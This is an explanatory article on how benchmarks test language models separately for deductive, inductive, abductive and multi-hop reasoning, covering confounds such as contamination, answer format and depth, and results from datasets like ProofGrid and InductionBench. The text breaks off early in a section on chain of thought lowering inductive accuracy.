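# Deductive, Inductive, Abductive and Multi-Hop Reasoning as Separate Tests of Language Models

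## Three kinds of inference, and what a test of one has to show

Deduction, induction and abduction are three kinds of inference, that is, three ways of getting from statements one already accepts to a new one. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1878), in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, told them apart with a bag of beans and three statements about it:

- Rule: every bean in this bag is white.
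- Case: these beans came out of the bag.
- Result: these beans are white.

Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. If a bag holds only white beans and a handful came from that bag, the beans in the handful must be white. Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule. If we draw a handful from the bag and every bean is white, we conclude that the whole bag is white. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case. Peirce imagines a room with several bags of beans and a handful of white beans on the table. One bag contains only white beans, so the handful probably came from it. He considered this only a fair guess, and in 1878 he still called it "hypothesis".

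AI researchers now use this division to organize their tests of language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The models get separate scores for deduction, induction and abduction, and often another for multi-hop reasoning, where one answer depends on an earlier one. Peirce was writing about arguments when he said that "all testing clearly depends on classification", but this also applies to language models, because a score for abduction means little unless the questions require abduction.

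### Three properties, two groups

Logicians sort inferences by three properties. An inference is ampliative if its conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. It is defeasible if new information can overturn it. And it is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion; in the formal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), if φ follows from a set of premises Σ, then φ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of research on abduction in language models, give entries that amount to this:

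| | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion go beyond the premises? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can new information overturn it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does adding premises always preserve it? | Yes | No | No |

In the bean example, finding a black bean further down the bag overturns the induction, and hearing from a housemate that they bought the handful at a shop this morning overturns the abduction. The deduction remains valid. A black bean in the bag would show that one of its premises, the rule, is false, but the result still follows from the rule and the case as stated.

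The last two rows are nearly the same row, since Salimi and colleagues treat defeasibility as the concept and non-monotonicity as the formal mechanism behind it. More awkward for anyone designing tests, induction and abduction have identical entries all the way down. A tester who checks only that the conclusion is uncertain and goes beyond the evidence has ruled out deduction and learned nothing else. (Philosophers still dispute whether the two are distinct at all.)

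In Peirce's example, the missing statement is the rule in induction and the case in abduction. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, build their test on this difference. They write out a small fictional world, delete a statement from it, and have the model restore the statement from observations. If the deleted statement gives a property to a whole class ("all cats are cute"), the question counts as induction. If it puts an individual in a class ("Amy is a cat"), the question counts as abduction. A deleted link between two classes ("all cats are felines") counts as both, so the two categories still overlap somewhat.

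### Hops

That table has no column for multi-hop reasoning, and adding one would be a mistake. To answer "Which river runs through Mozart's birthplace?", one has to get from Mozart to Salzburg, and then from Salzburg to the Salzach. Each of these is a hop, a step of inference or recall whose output the next step needs as input. Salzburg, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is called the bridge entity.

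The depth of a question is the number of dependent steps on the longest path from the given information to the answer, which is two here. Depth can be smaller than the total number of steps. "Did Mozart and Haydn come from the same town?" takes three steps, two lookups and a comparison, but its depth is two because neither lookup depends on the other.

The steps in a multi-hop question can be of any kind. In the Mozart question, both hops are recall, and the answer follows deductively from the two facts. Other two-hop problems combine different kinds of inference. If the bag of white beans in Peirce's room carries the label of a farm in Ohio, one can work out where the handful on the table grew by guessing that it came from the bag (abduction) and then applying the label (deduction). Or one draws a handful of white beans from a bag, concludes that all the beans in it are white (induction),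 and predicts that the next bean will be white (deduction). A question can be both multi-hop and abductive, because "multi-hop" describes how steps are linked and "abductive" describes a kind of step.

This already makes older results hard to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), a survey of how language models behave on reasoning tasks, reports that models of the GPT-3.5 generation seemed to struggle with multi-hop reasoning more in abductive tasks than in deductive ones. The difference could come from the abduction, the multiple hops, or the combination of the two.

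### What a score means

A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The tester sends the model a prompt, the text it has to respond to, and reports accuracy, the share of answers that are right. To interpret accuracy, we have to compare it with the score from guessing, and the right guessing strategy to compare against isn't always the obvious one.

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, built a test on the bean form. From 27 sets of terms such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", they made 216 abduction problems and 216 deduction problems with matching content. The model chooses among a statement, its negation, and "neither". Random guessing gets a third right, but always choosing "neither" gets 50%, because that is the correct answer to half the problems. On abduction, with no worked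 examples in the prompt, the best of the four models they tested was GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, at about 42%. The paper calls that slightly above chance, but it is well below the 50% from always choosing "neither".

Testers also have to decide whether the model may write out its work. In direct answering, the model gives only the answer. With chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps first. A model that answers directly may still carry out intermediate steps internally, which researchers call latent reasoning. Testers also can't always get a direct answer. In *AbductionBench*, a suite of 27 datasets for abduction, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) could only turn the built-in reasoning of Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash down to its minimum.

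Chain of thought can greatly raise or lower a model's abduction score. On ProofWriter, where the model must supply a missing fact that would make a conclusion follow from given rules, it raised the small model Gemma-4-E2B from 15.3% to 52.7%. On UniADILR, another test of abduction over explicit rules, it lowered the related Gemma-4-E4B from 40.0% to 2.7%. Salimi and colleagues score both tests by exact match with the expected answer, so some of that drop could come from how the model phrased its answer. Either way, a deduction score and an abduction score are comparable only if both were obtained with chain of thought or both without it.

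A model can also answer correctly without reasoning if its training text contained the test questions or close variants of them, which is called contamination. Peirce's beans, for example, have been in print since 1878 and are all over the internet, so a model that completes the argument correctly may just be remembering it. Models also did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same sort than on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, take this as a likely sign of contamination, and they expect some contamination even where developers act in good faith.

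A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without making the inference the tester wanted. If the Mozart question is changed to "What language do people speak in Mozart's birthplace?", a model can answer "German" from Mozart's name alone, without identifying Salzburg. New questions don't fix this, because the shortcut also works on questions the model has never seen. One study that Mondorf and Plank cover found that GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved a many-clue logic puzzle by matching it to familiar patterns, which worked until the puzzles became unfamiliar or more complex. Those models are long out of date, but making the problem bigger and checking whether accuracy holds is still a good way to detect shortcuts.

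The underlying issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were the capability itself. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

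Construct validity requires, in part, that scores on a test correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing, and only with those. This bears directly on whether to report kinds of reasoning under separate headings. If a deduction benchmark correlates as closely with an induction benchmark as with other deduction benchmarks, it may be a good test of something, but the label "deduction" adds little information about what it measures.

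### Four things to hold fixed

To isolate one kind of inference, a tester has to change the kind and keep everything else the same. Salimi and colleagues recommend that future abduction benchmarks use controlled variants that keep the same content and change one property at a time. Variation in four properties causes most of the confounding.

World knowledge is the most familiar confound. A model that doesn't know about the Salzach fails the Mozart question even if it links hops perfectly. Sun and Saparov object to abduction datasets made from everyday stories because a wrong answer may come from a gap in common sense. They put every needed fact in the prompt and use invented names for the classes, such as "wumpus". Bean and colleagues suggest testing the knowledge separately and adjusting the scores.

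A model's knowledge of the world can interfere with its reasoning even when the question doesn't require that knowledge. In the test by Abe and colleagues, GPT-4 got 47% of the abduction problems right when the rule agreed with common sense and 35% when the rule contradicted it, though the logical forms were the same.

Scores also vary with answer format. AbductionBench includes two versions of ART, a dataset of short everyday situations that need an explanation. Models averaged 84.5% when they chose from supplied explanations (hypothesis selection) and 38.2% when they had to produce their own (hypothesis generation). On e-CARE, a similar dataset about causes, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

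The gap is enormous, though it somewhat overstates the difference in difficulty, because guessing earns some correct answers in the multiple-choice version and another language model judges whether open answers match the reference explanation. Someone who tested deduction by multiple choice and abduction by open answer would find abduction far harder, but could have found the same difference by changing only the answer format.

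Tests that compare kinds of inference should also match in depth. Sun and Saparov control depth through the height of the tree of classes in their fictional worlds. In a low tree, Amy is a cat and cats are cute. In a taller one, Amy is a ragdoll, ragdolls are cats, cats are felines, and the property may be attached to any of these classes. With the lowest trees and a single missing statement, all seven models they tested scored above 80%, whether the missing statement called for induction or abduction. Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew taller, so comparing a shallow induction test with a deep abduction test would make the effect of depth look like a difference between the two kinds of inference.

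The number of acceptable answers is the hardest to equalize, because it depends on the kind of inference. The rule and the case together entail "these beans are white", and a checker can confirm it. But the white handful on the table might have come from the white bag, from a mixed bag if someone picked out the white ones, or from the shop. A scorer who accepts only the explanation the designer had in mind will mark reasonable abductions wrong, a problem that doesn't arise in the same way for deduction. Sun and Saparov address this with two scores, one for any set of hypotheses that explains all the observations and one for matching the intended, simplest set.

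Abe and colleagues come close to holding all four fixed. Their deduction and abduction problems use the same terms and the same three answer options, and each problem takes one step and has one correct answer. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 72% on deduction and 42% on abduction. This result is less clean than it looks, because problems where the right choice was "neither" account for 48 of the 66 correct answers separating the two scores, and GPT-4 got none of those problems right in abduction.

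Those are the problems where one of the other options follows deductively. If everything white was in the bag and these balls are white, then the balls were in the bag. The answer key instead gives "neither is a good explanation", because having been in the bag doesn't explain why the balls are white under that rule. That answer is defensible, but a model that deduced whenever it could would score zero on these problems, as GPT-4 did, and the reason might be how it interpreted the word "explanation". Adding eight worked examples to the prompt raised the score of Meta's Llama-3-70B on the abduction problems from 37% to 75%, which suggests that the original prompt hadn't made the task clear to it, but the same examples lowered GPT-4's score.

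## Deduction: conclusions that must follow from the premises

Deduction depends on entailment. A set of premises entails a conclusion if no situation makes every premise true and the conclusion false. Logicians write this as Γ ⊨ φ, where Γ is the set of premises and φ is the conclusion. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how language models adjust their reasoning effort, applies entailment to chains of steps. The input and all earlier steps must entail each new step, and the input and all the steps together must entail the answer.

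A single counterexample shows that entailment fails. "Some of the beans are white" doesn't entail "some of the beans aren't white", because in a bag of only white beans the first is true and the second is false. In conversation, most people would infer the second from the first anyway. Many older datasets got their answer keys by asking annotators what seemed to follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) call this "entailment by democracy" in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. A model can do well on such a dataset by repeating common mistakes.

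Entailments also differ in whether they depend on the meanings of words. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, so the inference would hold with any other adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom isn't overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. Most deduction benchmarks are designed to test the first kind, which logicians call formal entailment.

Benchmarks labeled "deduction" use one of three tasks. In the first, the model gets premises and a statement and must decide whether the statement follows, usually by choosing true, false or unknown. "False" means that the premises entail the statement's negation. In the second, the model must give a proof, a series of steps from the premises to the conclusion. In the third, the model must solve a constraint puzzle. For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal live in three houses in a row, Ann doesn't live at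 either end, and Ben lives to the right of Ann. Only the order Cal, Ann, Ben fits, so the clues entail that Cal lives on the left. ZebraLogic, a benchmark from 2025, consists of 1,000 puzzles of this type with more houses and more attributes.

Judging whether a statement follows, solving a logic puzzle and writing a proof are in theory the same problem, because premises entail a statement exactly when the premises plus its negation form a puzzle with no solution. In practice they require different skills. Someone can guess whether a statement follows. Puzzles can be solved by listing arrangements and crossing out the ones that break a clue, or by writing a short program to do it, which is why Arkoudas and Batzoglou left Sudoku and similar puzzles out of their benchmark. A proof is much harder to guess, and there is no standard method for writing one.

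### Invented words and counted steps

The easiest way to keep knowledge out of a deduction test is to make up the nouns. PrOntoQA, which Abulhair Saparov and He He introduced in 2022, does this with questions like the following:

> Every zumpus is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a lorpus. Every lorpus is loud. Every wumpus is a tumpus. No tumpus is sour. Sam is a zumpus. True or false: Sam is sour.

The solution takes three steps:

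1. Sam is a zumpus and every zumpus is a wumpus, so Sam is a wumpus.
2. Every wumpus is a tumpus, so Sam is a tumpus.
3. No tumpus is sour, so Sam isn't sour, and the answer is "false".

Each step needs the one before it, so the depth is three. The reasoning could also fork after the first step. It follows just as validly that Sam is a lorpus and therefore loud, but this doesn't help answer the question. These forks were the hard part for early models. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the PrOntoQA results as showing that models could make individual steps correctly but struggled when they had to explore several valid ones.

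PrOntoQA needs only one rule of inference, modus ponens (from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q"). A model could master that rule and still be unable to argue by contradiction, so in 2023 Saparov and colleagues released PrOntoQA-OOD, which tests more rules and includes proofs unlike the worked examples in the prompt. The models of that year could combine familiar rules in new ways, but they had trouble with proofs longer than the examples. They also needed to see an example of proof by cases or by contradiction before they could produce one.

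RuleTaker and ProofWriter, two slightly older datasets, contain sentences that a program assembles from ordinary words, such as "Big people are rough." The program also derives the answers, so the number of steps each one takes (its depth) is known. RuleTaker has five versions that differ in depth, so a tester can train a model on shallow questions and test it on deeper ones. ProofWriter also requires the model to give the proof, which a program can check. Both datasets have a maximum depth of five.

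Some of what these two datasets test isn't deduction in the strict sense. Suppose the premises are that Dave is green and that anyone who is young and round is kind. They entail neither that Dave is kind nor that he isn't, so the answer should be "unknown". RuleTaker answers "false" because it uses the closed-world assumption, under which anything that can't be derived counts as false. Adding the premises that Dave is young and round changes the answer to "true". Entailment is monotonic, so an added premise can never overturn a conclusion. ProofWriter also has an open-world version, which does use "unknown".

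People wrote FOLIO's questions, starting from randomly chosen Wikipedia pages. The sentences are more varied and the logic is richer than in RuleTaker, but the dataset is much smaller, at 1,435 examples, and gives less control over the background knowledge readers use. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reproduce one question about whether a sea eel is an eel. According to the premises, eels are fish, no fish is a plant, everything is a plant or an animal, animals breathe, nothing that breathes is paper, and a sea eel that is an eel or a plant is also an eel or an animal. All of these premises would be true if sea eels were some other kind of animal, so it doesn't follow from their form alone that a sea eel is an eel, but anyone who has heard of eels will want to say that it does.

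Models can still take shortcuts when problems use invented words. One study that Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite found that BERT, a language model from 2018, solved fairly abstract logic problems by picking up statistical features of the problems instead of learning to reason. Another, which Hua and colleagues describe, tested LLaMA-2 partly on ProofWriter and concluded that the model mostly matched templates and couldn't generalize to new logical rules.

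These results are mainly of historical interest. Arkoudas and Batzoglou now rate RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO as highly saturated, which means scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

### Believable conclusions and everyday wording

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though all three statements are true. Replacing "roses" with "cats" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. People who accept the original argument show belief bias, which *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) defines as judging a conclusion by its fit with existing beliefs instead of by its logical validity.

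Language models show belief bias too. In the best-known study, Dasgupta and colleagues gave several models syllogisms, other inference questions, and the Wason selection task, in which one picks the cards to turn over to test a rule. Tang and Kejriwal report that the models' answers depended on the content of the questions as well as their form. They also describe a study by Itzhak and colleagues of three biases, including belief bias, in which models tuned to follow instructions showed more bias than the untuned versions. Both studies used models from roughly GPT-3.5's generation.

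ContextHub, a benchmark by Hua and colleagues, separates form from content more systematically. They generated 256 logical forms and expressed each one both with meaningless strings of letters and in everyday prose on subjects such as health or religion, for a total of 18,240 questions. Claude 3 Opus wrote the prose versions, and five annotators reviewed samples. In an abstract question from the first version of *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the model must find the value of caunc from the rule "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz" and the fact that ybyz is false. In the everyday version, the rule is that land that has experienced uplift or powerful erosion will have tall, steep mountains. The area in question has none, and the model must decide whether one can determine if powerful erosion shaped it.

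The results differ greatly between the two wordings. The table shows two models' F1 scores on the deductive questions, averaged over the answers true, false and unknown. F1 penalizes both missed answers and false alarms. The everyday scores are also averaged over the nine subjects in Hua and colleagues' main results. Levels 1 to 4 correspond to depths of two to five in the tree that generates the question.

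| Level | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, everyday | Llama-3.1-8B, abstract | Llama-3.1-8B, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 91.7 | 53.6 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 49.0 |

Hua and colleagues rightly conclude that stronger models do better on abstract logic while smaller ones lean on context. GPT-4o was one of the best models of 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B is small enough to run on a good laptop. GPT-4o leads by 22 to 47 points when the problems use meaningless letters but, surprisingly, is slightly behind at every level when they use everyday prose.

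The everyday questions probably add a difficulty other than the logic, since GPT-4o can work out a chain of ORs and NOTs when it is written in letters. The mountain example suggests two possible difficulties. First, its rule is geologically wrong, because erosion also wears mountains down, and a model that has learned this may be less likely to apply the rule. Second, the model must give a value in the abstract version, but in the everyday version it must say whether something can be determined, and the correct answer is "yes, it didn't".

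Outright errors in the questions can't explain much of the gap, because more than 96% of a checked sample matched the intended form at every level. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 1,280 everyday questions, it was nearly perfect on the easier everyday levels, whereas training on the same number of abstract questions carried over poorly to everyday ones. All of these questions came from the same 256 forms, so GPT-3.5 may partly have learned the answer to each form. But the abstract training covered those forms too, so most of the benefit probably came from learning to read the prose.

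The mountain example is also hard to classify. Hua and colleagues divide ContextHub into a deductive half and an abductive half, and the example fits their description of the abductive half, which goes from an observation back to the premises. But the reasoning is deductive, because if either cause would have produced mountains and there are no mountains, then there must have been no powerful erosion.

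### Proofs that a program can check

ProofGrid, the benchmark in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's May 2026 study, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, or fill in missing parts. Most use propositional logic, which has only letters, standing for unspecified statements, and words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". The researchers designed a small language for the proofs and explain it in the prompt, and a program checks each line.

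Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models on three sets of proof-writing problems. In the first set, the shortest correct proof that any model found had a median length of 19 lines. Proofs in the second set are about ten times as long. The third set has harder combinatorial problems and a simpler notation. A strict checker rejects a proof for any slip. A lenient checker repairs missing semicolons, ignores double negations, and accepts a step that takes the left half of "A and B" where it should take the right half, but it still rejects a proof if a conclusion doesn't follow. The table gives each model's lenient score and then its strict score, in percent.

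| Model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 / 92 | 94 / 44 | 72 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 / 84 | 87 / 12 | 53 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 / 93 | 14 / 10 | 44 / 41 |
| GPT-4o | 15 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Progress was fast, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from late 2025 or early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's results are the most instructive, because it ties for first place on the first set but falls to 14% on the second, even though both use the same logic, rules and notation. Nobody would have predicted the second score from the first alone, so even "writes proofs in propositional logic" is too broad a description of what either score measures.

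In the third set, a model can list up to five earlier statements and give a new one as their consequence. The checker then uses a solver to test whether the listed statements could all be true while the new one is false. If they couldn't, the listed statements entail the new one by definition, and the checker accepts the step.

The largest problems there aren't the hardest. Most of the leading models did very well on long chains of "if" statements, which can be solved by working forward from the first premise. But no model reached 40% on a family of problems about two groups of points, left and right, with lines between them. The premises require selecting at least half the lines at each point on the left and at most half at each point on the right, which is impossible in the chosen examples. A person who knew these requirements could show the conflict by counting the lines. But the premises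 express them without numbers, as many short formulas, none of which looks contradictory on its own.

Models' proofs often failed because of a step that the models could identify as invalid when asked. GPT-5.2, for example, derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one logical error from each proof that failed this way, 928 in all from nine leading models, and asked the model that had made it whether the conclusion followed. The models answered "no" every time and, on average, rated the errors between trivial and easy. A model that rejected every inference would also have scored 100%, since "no" was always the right answer, but these models supported their answers with counterexamples, so they could judge entailment despite making these errors in their proofs.

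Language models are better at checking whole proofs than at writing them. On a set of 300 proofs for mostly the same problems as in the third set, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 96% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 judged 93% correctly. A faulty proof counted as correctly judged only if the model also found the bad step. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because 247 of the proofs are correct and approving every proof would score 82%. On the 53 faulty proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5.2 scored 64%. On another set, with equal numbers of correct and faulty proofs, GPT-4o scored 51%, about chance, when asked only whether each proof was correct, and 23% when it also had to identify the error.

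### Why finding a proof takes more than deduction

Checking a proof is purely deductive. The checker asks whether each line follows from what came before. If every line does, the proof is valid, regardless of how anyone thought of it.

Someone still has to find the steps of a proof, and entailment doesn't help much with this because infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of premises. From A alone, one can derive "A or B", "A or C", "A and A" and so on. Almost all of these valid steps are useless. PrOntoQA's forks are a small version of the same problem, with only two valid steps to choose from.

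The choice of which intermediate results to prove can greatly affect the length of a proof. In one family of ProofGrid problems, tasks form a pyramid in which each task depends on two tasks below it and can be completed in two ways. The goal is to prove that the top task gets done. A model can write a valid proof by going through every combination of ways to complete the bottom row, but the length of that proof grows exponentially with the height of the pyramid. It can write a shorter valid proof by first proving that every task in the second row gets done one way or the other, then using that result to prove the same for the third row, and continuing upward.

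Sometimes the choice comes from another kind of inference. In more than a dozen problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the premises as a disguised map-coloring problem, although they consisted only of letters and logical connectives. In one of these, it found four points that were all connected to each other and built its proof around the fact that there were only three colors. Guessing what the premises encode from a pattern in them is abduction. The finished proof doesn't depend on that guess, since every line follows from the premises.

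In autumn 2026, AI systems found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. OpenAI (2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely one can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems, also with a Lean version.

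These results are hard to reconcile with any claim that AI can't carry out long deductions, but they don't contradict the ProofGrid scores. The models in that study are at least half a year older, and they had to write their proofs in an unfamiliar notation without a checker to report errors. The scores also reflect failed attempts, which don't appear in a published proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 72% is best read as the success rate of one early-2026 model under ProofGrid's conditions.

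The conjectures are also the clearest examples of the gap between checking a proof and finding one. In the strict logical sense, deduction adds nothing to what the premises contain, so if the axioms of mathematics entail the Unique Games Conjecture today, they always did. People can still learn a great deal from a proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call it untenable to claim that Fermat's last theorem adds no information to the axioms, since mathematicians could only suspect that it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it. Proving the Unique Games Conjecture took a new idea. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI proof introduces a completely new construction. Lean can confirm that the construction works, but it could not have produced it.

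## Induction: finding a general rule from examples

An induction test usually gives the model pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. The model has to find a function f such that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every pair, and then apply f to a new x. Only the first step is induction; the second is deduction, because the rule and the new input together entail the output.

The pairs alone never determine f. Suppose a sequence starts 2, 4, 8. Most people will say 16 comes next, because each number is double the one before. But n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then it gives 14. In fact any number c can come next, because the rule

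2ⁿ + (c − 16)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

gives 2, 4, 8 and then c. The added term is zero at the first three positions and c − 16 at the fourth. A longer sequence doesn't help, since the same trick works on whatever number comes after it.

This is a problem for a test with one answer key. A model that answers 14 and gives n² − n + 2 as its rule has met the definition, but it scores zero. The key tests whether the model picks the same rule as the tester. That may still be worth testing, since someone who kept answering 14 would be a poor scientist. Wu and colleagues build the tester's preference into their definition by asking for the simplest function that fits.

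One remedy is to accept any rule that reproduces the examples, as Sun and Saparov do with the more lenient of their two scores. Another is to tell the model what kind of rule to look for. For example, if the model is told that each number is a fixed multiple of the one before, then 2, 4, 8 can only continue with 16. Specifying the kind of rule makes the answer key fair, but it also leaves the model less to infer, and if the tester restricts the possible rules enough, the model is just picking from a short list.

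### Finding the rule and applying it

A model that gets a new case wrong may have failed to find the rule, or it may have found the rule and applied it incorrectly. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, tried to separate these two failures with a method called SolverLearner. The model sees eight examples and writes down the rule, usually as a Python program. An interpreter then runs the program on the test questions, so the model never applies the rule itself.

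One of the tasks is addition in an unknown number base. One can work out the base from the last digits of "76+76 is 174". Six plus six is twelve, but the answer ends in 4, so the other eight must have been carried and the base is 8. The other tasks use sentences with a scrambled word order ("bananas bob likes"), rooms where the compass directions have changed, and ciphers.

Cheng and colleagues compared SolverLearner with two other conditions. In the first, which they treat as pure deduction, the model gets the rule and no examples. In the second, it gets only examples and has to answer a new question itself. The table shows percentage accuracy on addition.

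| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the base | 60.0 | 69.7 | 99.9 | 55.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4, given examples | 25.5 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4, writing a program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, given the base | 71.0 | 18.5 | 99.6 | 33.4 | 86.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, given examples | 26.9 | 8.3 | 65.9 | 10.5 | 75.2 |
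| Claude 3 Sonnet, writing a program | 0 | 0 | 100 | 9.5 | 100 |

With SolverLearner, GPT-4 also scored 100% on the other three tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that deduction is harder than induction for language models.

The results show that GPT-4 could find rules it couldn't reliably apply, so a low score in the second row is poor evidence of weak induction. In another test, GPT-3.5 had to work out the results of correct addition programs without an interpreter. It got 93% right in base 10 and 15% in base 11.

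The general conclusion has much weaker support. The prompt specifies addition in an unknown base, which leaves only a handful of rules to choose from. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the task would become overwhelmingly complex without this restriction. Since one correct program answers every test question, a score of 100% may reflect a single successful induction. For example, GPT-3.5's programs scored either 0% or 100% on each of the seven arrangements of compass directions.

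The deduction scores have problems too. In the room task, the prompt describes a room 500 units wide and 500 high, with the model in the middle and the chair to the east, but doesn't specify how far east. The answer key puts the chair against the wall, which a model can learn only from the examples. GPT-4 scored 12% on this task with ordinary compass directions and no examples, and 100% with eight examples. The 12% can't be a failure of deduction, because the premises don't entail the answer.

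Then there is Claude 3 Sonnet, which did better in bases 8, 9 and 11 when it got the base than when it had to write a program. For this model, on these sums, induction looks like the harder half. (Or programming does, since SolverLearner requires that as well.)

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, a 2023 study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues, found the same gap between proposing rules and applying them that Cheng and colleagues found with GPT-4. The models proposed rules, an interpreter checked them against the examples, and the models revised the ones that failed. This worked well on several kinds of task, including small grid puzzles. But the models were much worse than the interpreter at applying the rules they had proposed.

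Models can also get new cases right without producing a correct rule. Claude 3 Sonnet got 27% of the base-8 sums right from examples alone, though the program it wrote got none right. MIRAGE, a 2024 benchmark by Jiachun Li and colleagues, scores the rule and the next case separately, and models often got the next case right without having a correct rule. They seemed to rely on the examples most similar to the new input, a shortcut that works as long as a similar example is available.

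A benchmark that scores only the next case doesn't show whether a model found the rule, because a model can predict that case correctly without the rule or fail to apply a rule it has found.

### Examples that do determine the rule

SolverLearner avoids the 2, 4, 8 problem by offering very few rules, while *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids it with a theorem. In this test, models have to work out how a hidden function rewrites strings of letters. For example, the function might change an "a" right after a "b" into a "b" and leave everything else the same.

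The functions belong to three classes, which differ in where the rule looks:

- In an input-strictly-local function, the fate of a letter depends on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it in the input.
- In a left output-strictly-local function, it depends on the letter and the last k − 1 letters of the output so far.
- A right output-strictly-local function does the same from the other end of the string.

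For example, with k = 2, the rule about "a" and "b" turns the string "baa" into "bba" if it depends on the input, because only the first "a" comes after a "b". If it depends on the output, the result is "bbb", because the first "a" becomes a "b", so the second "a" now follows a "b" and changes too.

These classes are at the bottom of the subregular hierarchy, which ranks string functions by complexity. Algorithms can provably recover any function in them from a limited set of examples in polynomial time. For an input-strictly-local function, the outputs for every string of up to k letters are enough. There are six such strings for a two-letter alphabet and k = 2 ("a", "b", "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb"), and 340 for a four-letter alphabet and k = 4. The prompt gives the class, the alphabet and k, so only one function fits the examples. That function has a unique shortest set of rules, which a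 program can compare with the model's answer.

Hua and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. In one of the harder settings, with k = 4, four letters, three rules and twice the necessary examples, five of the six models, including GPT-4o, never produced a set of rules that reproduced all the examples. OpenAI's o3-mini did so for five of thirty functions, with one success out of ten in each of two classes and three out of ten in the third. It found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, typically about two of the three.

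Raising k lowered accuracy far more than adding letters to the alphabet. Additional examples also lowered accuracy, even though more evidence should make a rule easier to find. When the prompt contained four or five times the necessary examples, the share of functions that the models got right fell almost to zero. Repeating the same examples to make the prompt equally long did much less damage, so the length of the prompt wasn't the main cause. Stricter scoring doesn't explain the drop either, at least for the input-based class, where any rules that stay within the stated k and fit the necessary examples will also fit all the others.

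The overall scores depend a lot on how the average is weighted. On Hua and colleagues' main leaderboard, which gives more weight to settings with more possible rules, o3-mini scores 5.7%. With logarithmic weights, the same answers score 33.9%.

Now that models routinely write and run code, a model could also look up the known learning algorithm, implement it, and get everything right without doing any induction. Hua and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and added a second leaderboard with a different class of functions.

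GPT-4 got 100% on Cheng and colleagues' addition task, which had only a few plausible bases. The newer GPT-4o got 0% on *InductionBench* in the setting above, where the paper's formula gives about 2.8 million possible sets of three rules. Whether induction is easier than deduction for a language model depends on how many rules it has to search through and how laborious they are to apply, so neither study can settle the question in general.

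### When writing out steps lowers accuracy

The two best-performing models in *InductionBench* were reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Later that spring, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*.

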